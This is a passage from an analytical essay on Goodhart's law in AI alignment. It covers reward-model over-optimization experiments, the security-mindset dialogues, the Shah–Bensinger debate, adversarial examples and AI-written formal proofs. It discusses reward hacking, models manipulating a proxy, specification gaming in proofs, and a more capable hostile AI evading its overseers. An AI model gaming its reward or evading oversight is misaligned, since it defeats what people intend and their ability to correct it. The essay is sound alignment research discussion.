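Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They penalize the agent for drifting from the best uninformed behaviour. If some of those uninformed policies turn out better than others, then however few bits the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and optimization strength gives an average value above V₀. The result guarantees that such a combination exists, but it doesn't specify how hard to optimize a proxy the designer already has. The model also leaves out designers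 who correct the goal as they watch the agent work, which Marklund and colleagues recommend studying.

### Measuring over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the classic experiment at OpenAI in 2022, using models of the GPT-3 generation, and reported it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true goal. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, used 90% of the pairs to train smaller proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized a language model against each proxy.

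They did this in two ways, by taking the best of n answers and by reinforcement learning. In both, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed

d × (α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. That can be a long way in terms of n. If the best n were 100, the formula would put the point of no gain at about 5 million. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d.

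Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks and less over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference, although Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

These results support the broad claim that strongly optimizing an imperfect proxy can harm the goal it stands for. They are weaker evidence about very small errors. In the range tested, better proxies failed later and more gently, and no tiny flaw suddenly decided the outcome. But the experiment measured average scores, and we can learn little from them about rare disasters. Its true goal was also a neural network from the same family as the proxies, and the experiment left out mistakes in turning human wishes into labels.

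The normal-error formula can't explain why the gold score falls, because it predicts that the gold score always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in which optimized answers fall outside the range the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

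Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails, another possible explanation for the 2022 curves, in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would take 13 nats and raise the average score by about 0.02. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, too many to search, so one with an extreme score may exist. Their preferred explanation is that the error depends on the true value, the case in which the theorems guarantee least.

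El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a small simulation to show how such a dependence could arise. A recommender system chooses content for a user whose tastes shift towards whatever it has already shown. The proxy underestimates this effect by a factor of ten. Among 100,000 versions of the system, the one with the highest proxy score (61,099) had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. Across all versions, the correlation between the two scores was 0.8. The simulation shows how badly a proxy can mislead even when it correlates well with the true goal, but it shows little about small errors, because the error in this proxy was large.

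Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization. Drawing on the theorems on tails, they reason that every trained system has some error, and that nobody can tell in advance whether the error is a harmless kind or where the breaking point lies. They consider the strong form of Goodhart's law the plausible default, because the conditions for a good outcome are narrow. But the worst outcomes in the theorems also come from specially constructed cases, and nobody has shown which kind of case is typical.

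The 2022 experiment also counts somewhat against the claim about breaking points. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for searches of up to 60,000. However, they could fit the formula only because they could measure the gold score, and they warn that the formula may fail once models can manipulate the proxy.

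## Does alignment therefore need mathematical precision?

Gao and colleagues could consult their true goal at any time, but nobody has a computer model of what people really want from a powerful AI system. Garrabrant's answer is to understand the system well enough beforehand, as a mathematician would. Defenders of this approach drew mostly on computer security, where systems often pass every ordinary test and then fail once someone looks for a flaw.

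### Security mindset

The term "security mindset" comes from the security expert Bruce Schneier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, built on the idea in two fictional dialogues in November 2017, seven months before Garrabrant's post. In the first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a security professional named Coral explains the mindset to Amber, a philanthropist.

Coral describes a program that takes one kilobyte of input, which allows more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Given a billion random inputs a second, the program would run until the end of the universe without failing, but an attacker who understands the code may still find a bad input. Coral adds that the optimization matters more than the attacker, because optimization selects for odd states that would otherwise come up only by accident.

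This is very close to Garrabrant's argument, but the attacker's search is far more powerful than the one in the post's calculations. Drawing inputs at random would take around 10²³⁰⁰ draws to find a bad one, but the attacker finds one by reading the code and working towards the flaw.

A programmer with what Coral calls ordinary paranoia imagines a thief reading the file of passwords, so they encrypt the file and hide the key. Someone with security mindset doesn't want to depend on the file staying secret, so they store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to turn back into it. The computer can still check a password, but a thief who reads the file can't log in with the hashes.

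Amber wonders whether more hidden keys would do just as well. Coral answers that the chances of finding them aren't independent. If a thief had a separate 10% chance of finding each of seven keys, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But if there is also a 1% chance of a bug that lets the thief read the whole disk, the chance of finding all seven is about 1%, and hiding more keys would barely lower it.

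Coral also suggests writing down the reasons for thinking a system is safe as plain facts, then asking whether you believe them. For example, "every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, and no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses" is better than "nobody can guess the password." If 50 bits means that each password is equally likely to be any of 2⁵⁰ possibilities, a trillion guesses have about a 0.09% chance of finding a given one. The trillion-guess limit assumes one guess per second on each connection, fewer than 300,000 connections, and less than a month of trying, which comes to about 780 billion guesses. Stating these numbers lets anyone who doubts the conclusion see which one to question.

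Here the security expert plays much the same role as Garrabrant's mathematician. Yudkowsky writes that he is trying to do something similar for AI by replacing "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with specific claims about which networks a training process can reach.

The second dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), extends the advice to any complex system that has to withstand strong optimization, whether from outside or from within. Coral acknowledges that a new kind of secure system takes at least two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less, and calls that estimate optimistic. Security can also limit features, as in OpenBSD, an operating system built for security that can't do a tenth of what the popular Ubuntu does. Coral accepts that for products that can't do much harm, fixing bugs as they turn up is often the right decision.

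### Why no enemy is needed

In July 2018, Rob Bensinger of MIRI read Garrabrant's post as an attempt to state the dialogues' core claim more explicitly. In 2019 he reported that Garrabrant had once told him the post distils a core idea of the first dialogue, perhaps the main one. Bensinger thought the problem comes from optimization that finds loopholes and creates strange, extreme situations. He saw hostility as a likely result if designers get this badly wrong, but not as the source of the problem.

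Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argued that we should expect this because odd cases tend to lie at extremes, where a given measure is often highest. Suppose a machine has 20 settings, each between 0 and 1, and its score is a weighted sum of them. The best design puts every setting at exactly 0 or 1. If an engineer tests settings at random, the chance that all 20 lie within 0.05 of an end is 10⁻²⁰. The engineer will almost certainly never test anything like the design an optimizer would pick first, even though nothing in the machine is hostile.

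Many real scores peak somewhere in the middle, so optimization tends to amplify small errors but doesn't always. Amplification also requires the search to favour the flaw, which is the condition behind Shlegeris's distinction between a scheming AI and ordinary training. But Soares adds that separate flaws can combine. A program may have a dozen weaknesses, none serious in normal use, and a clever search can chain them all together.

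### Shah's doubts

In 2018, Shah doubted that the argument applied to weaker systems, because people often work against one another yet keep each other in check fairly well without any deep understanding of how humans work. Shah suggested that people might be able to preserve this balance step by step as AI systems became more powerful.

Bensinger answered that making software secure against people takes the same kind of work as making it secure against a superintelligence, but that failures usually do much less damage when the attackers are human. Shah agreed about a superintelligence with a fixed numerical goal, but didn't expect real AI systems to look like a single agent pursuing particular preferences, and couldn't yet say exactly why.

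Bensinger is right that people break into each other's software all the time. But people have roughly equal abilities, and no one can search through more plans than everyone else together can examine. That balance could hold as AI systems improve if the systems doing the checking improve as well, but probably not if one system gets far ahead of the rest.

The argument resumed in 2019, when Ben Pace wrote on LessWrong that understanding an AI system better can make it more useful without making it more secure. Guards who watch prisoners in one building can get better work out of them there, but the prisoners can dig their tunnel from the next building. Shah replied that developers can avoid building powerful adversaries. He said they should try to make AI systems that want to do what people want. If they can't, they can limit the systems' power or decline to build them. Defending against a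 hostile system much more capable than its makers should be the last resort. Shah still thought developers would need very low failure rates, because a chance failure could create an adversary. Until one did, nothing would be searching for the failures, so a measured failure rate would be roughly accurate.

According to Bensinger, MIRI had the same aim. Yudkowsky's first line of defence was also an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone, and he proposed asking whether a design would do harm if it suddenly became all-powerful. If it would, he considered the design wrong, even if the system was currently too weak to do harm. The disagreement was about how hard it is to avoid creating a powerful adversary. Yudkowsky thought it was very hard, and wanted methods that would still work if a system had much more optimization power than its makers intended.

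Shah agreed that such methods would be better, other things being equal, but thought they would take much more time and effort, which people might not have. Shah also said that evidence for a sudden jump in AI abilities would radically change this view. The disagreement seems to depend mainly on how quickly abilities grow. If growth is slow, developers can correct mistakes as they go, and the extra precision may not be worth the delay. But they may be unable to recover from the first serious mistake if growth is fast.

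Shah hoped in particular for early failures that were bad enough to notice but not catastrophic, so that developers would learn which situations they had overlooked. By Bensinger's account, Yudkowsky thought developers might have little time to adapt. His main concern was how capable AI systems would become and how fast, whether or not there was a sudden jump. He considered even a year a short time, and his example was DeepMind's AlphaZero, which went from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than humans within a day.

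Shah also argued that useful AI systems would probably be unsure of their goal. An extreme option tends to be good for only a few goals, so a system that considered several possible goals would avoid it. Such a system might also learn caution from people, and it would easily learn that people don't want to die.

The earlier example of a rare error, where a bad option scores 10 but is really worth −100, shows when this works. Suppose a system averages over 100 candidate goals. If only one of them has the error, the option's average score is −98.9, and the system will never choose it. If all 100 have it, the average is 10 and the uncertainty doesn't help. Candidate goals learned from the same data, or from people with the same blind spots, could easily share errors. Shah's argument therefore works well for errors that vary from one candidate to the next, but those may not be the most worrying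 ones.

### Bugs, noisy labels and adversarial examples

Shah also drew on machine-learning practice. In 2018 the AI company OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, to play the video game Dota 2. A version with a serious bug still learned to beat human players. Shah had heard and seen similar things elsewhere, and concluded that damaging one part of an AI system will usually make it perform worse without making it dangerous. The same newsletter also lists the bug with the comment "Not encouraging for safety." Both reactions are reasonable, because the system coped with the bug, but winning despite a serious bug also gives developers less reason to look for one.

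How reassuring harmless bugs are depends on the kind of error. A bug that slows down learning leaves the goal unchanged. A bug that makes the reward too low for some good options leads the system to avoid them, which reduces performance but is rarely a disaster. The dangerous kind of error makes a terrible option score too high, and a few harmless bugs of other kinds are little evidence about how much damage it would do.

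In Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), the optimist, Simplicia, points out that a network can learn to read handwritten digits well from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the right label is still slightly more common than each wrong one. She asks why, if that carries over to advanced AI, mistakes in human ratings should lead to death and not to slightly worse performance.

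Arithmetic explains the digit result. If twenty random labels are spread evenly over ten digits, each digit gets two, and the one correct label brings the correct digit to three. Across thousands of images, that margin is enough for the network to learn the correct digit. But this works only because the mistakes are random. If most raters make the same mistake about the same kind of answer, the wrong label is the most common one, the network will learn it, and more data will only make things worse. Human ratings contain many such mistakes, since people tend to approve of what looks good to them.

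Doomimir, the pessimist, objects more broadly that learning the right behaviour on training data was never the hard part. Intelligence is useful and dangerous because it searches for new ways to reach a goal, and success on familiar data doesn't show where a powerful search will end up. Doomimir also doubts that small trials would help, since a con man who returns a $5 loan may only be hoping for a bigger one. Simplicia replies that this kind of pessimism should still yield testable predictions, and suggests that different kinds of system may behave differently.

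Researchers can test part of this on image classifiers, because they can search for the classifiers' mistakes directly. The best example in Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) comes from Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger one of radius 1.3, in a space of many dimensions. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million test points, so its error rate was very probably below one in three million. Yet the boundary it had learned was wrong in most directions and cut through the spheres, so there were points on them that it would misclassify. Random testing had missed all of these points, but someone who knows the network's weights can follow its gradients towards them, which makes this an unusually clear case of what Garrabrant was worried about.

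Davis doesn't think the problem is hopeless. Developers can search for such mistakes during training and teach the network to resist them. Aleksander Madry and colleagues did this for handwritten digits. To fool their network, an attacker had to make changes that a person would also notice, such as erasing part of a 9 to turn it into a 4. Guy Gaziv and colleagues also trained networks this way, using photographs. Small changes designed to fool these networks also changed what people reported seeing in a brief glance, whereas random changes of the same size had no effect on people. Davis takes this as a clue that better training could remove most of the strange errors.

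Adversarial training counts in favour of experimental methods, but one reader objected that it needs a list of permitted attacks and a reliable source of correct answers. For photographs, researchers can limit how far each image may change and assume that its label stays the same. Both requirements are harder to meet for a powerful AI system, because it could change almost anything about the world and people may have blind spots about which results are good.

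### How different is too different?

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objected that the argument may prove too much. If strong optimization of a slightly wrong goal ruins everything, people should be disastrous to one another, since no two people have exactly the same values. For example, Yudkowsky has suggested that a future without boredom would be worthless, because its inhabitants might replay one perfect experience forever, but some of Carlsmith's friends think such a future would be fine. Even two people who only wanted to maximize pleasure might disagree slightly about what the best pleasure is, and each would then fill the universe with something the other considered almost worthless. Taken far enough, the argument implies that you can't trust yourself after reading a book that changes your values a little.

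Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and thinks many people would do much better with that kind of power than a badly aligned AI would. The point is that anyone who appeals to extremal Goodhart has to say when and why the correlation between two goals breaks down. If the correlation holds between different people's goals, we may learn something about AI from the reasons it does.

This is the best objection, and the earlier results partly answer it. If two people's valuations of every possible future differed by at most ε, either could let the other choose the future and lose at most 2ε. But people mostly compare their values on familiar questions, such as whether to steal or give to charity. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison with train lines that share a track through the city and then split toward different towns. Two people, or a person and an AI, can agree about everything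 they have ever discussed and still want very different universes. No general argument about optimization can settle whether they do, because that depends on the particular minds.

### Definitions and proofs

Komponisto, a reader of Garrabrant's post, agreed that optimization amplifies and that alignment needs a mathematical mindset, but thought the discussion had misunderstood what a mathematical mindset is. On this view, a concern with proofs is closer to programming or security, while mathematics is mainly about finding definitions, and a great definition makes the proofs short. For example, people had wondered about the nature of space for centuries before Felix Hausdorff defined a topological space. His definition gave them a better concept rather than recording what they had already meant.

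In 2018 this could have seemed a matter of taste, because proofs and definitions both took experts a long time. AI systems have since made proofs much faster to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof is 13 million lines long. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years.

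The software proofs provide what Coral asked for. According to OpenNET (2026), a Russian news site about open-source software, the project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers automatically converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude proved that the tested code wouldn't crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so sampling could never come close to covering them. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

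But "the program doesn't crash" is unusually easy to state, and it means much the same for every program. Other properties need more care. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list, and asks for a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the proof would be correct even though the program is useless. A formal statement is also a proxy for what its writer wants, and an AI system that searches for any program it can prove meets the statement is optimizing that proxy. Mistakes in the statement therefore matter more as proofs become easier to produce.

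In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the cryptography company Succinct, most of the human work went into statements and definitions, which people had to review over dozens of rounds. No proof can guarantee that a formal statement matches what its writer meant. A short theorem is easy enough to check by eye, but checking a full cryptographic protocol may require reading a thousand lines of Lean.

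Sometimes a machine can write the statement too. *lf-lean*, from Anthropic's October project partner Theorem Labs, describes a tool that reads code in one proof language and works out what any correct translation into another must satisfy. AI models translated 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook without help. People solved six very hard ones in about two days of work, and the models did the rest. But the textbook already defined exactly what the right answer was, and there is no such original to copy for "an AI system that does what people want".

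So komponisto's distinction has held up well. It also fits Garrabrant's third note, in which he asks for understanding, not a guarantee. A proof of 13 million lines can make a theorem certain without helping anyone understand it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, still has to produce a document that lets people explore the modern proof. Buzzard doubts that Anthropic will produce one, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

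### What became of MIRI's programme

MIRI gave up on its mathematical programme before proofs became easy to produce. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the organisation's top priority was now public communication and policy. MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful about international agreements to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

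Two months later, MIRI (2024) announced that it would part with its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, at the end of June. Yudkowsky and Soares had set up and backed the team, but as AI advanced they came to doubt that this type of work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both. It praised the team's research and said the members would continue as independent researchers. Garrabrant's co-author Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

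None of this shows that Garrabrant was wrong about optimization, and MIRI didn't say he was. But he wrote the post for people who asked why anyone would do mathematics when time might be short, and six years later MIRI gave lack of time as its reason for stopping.
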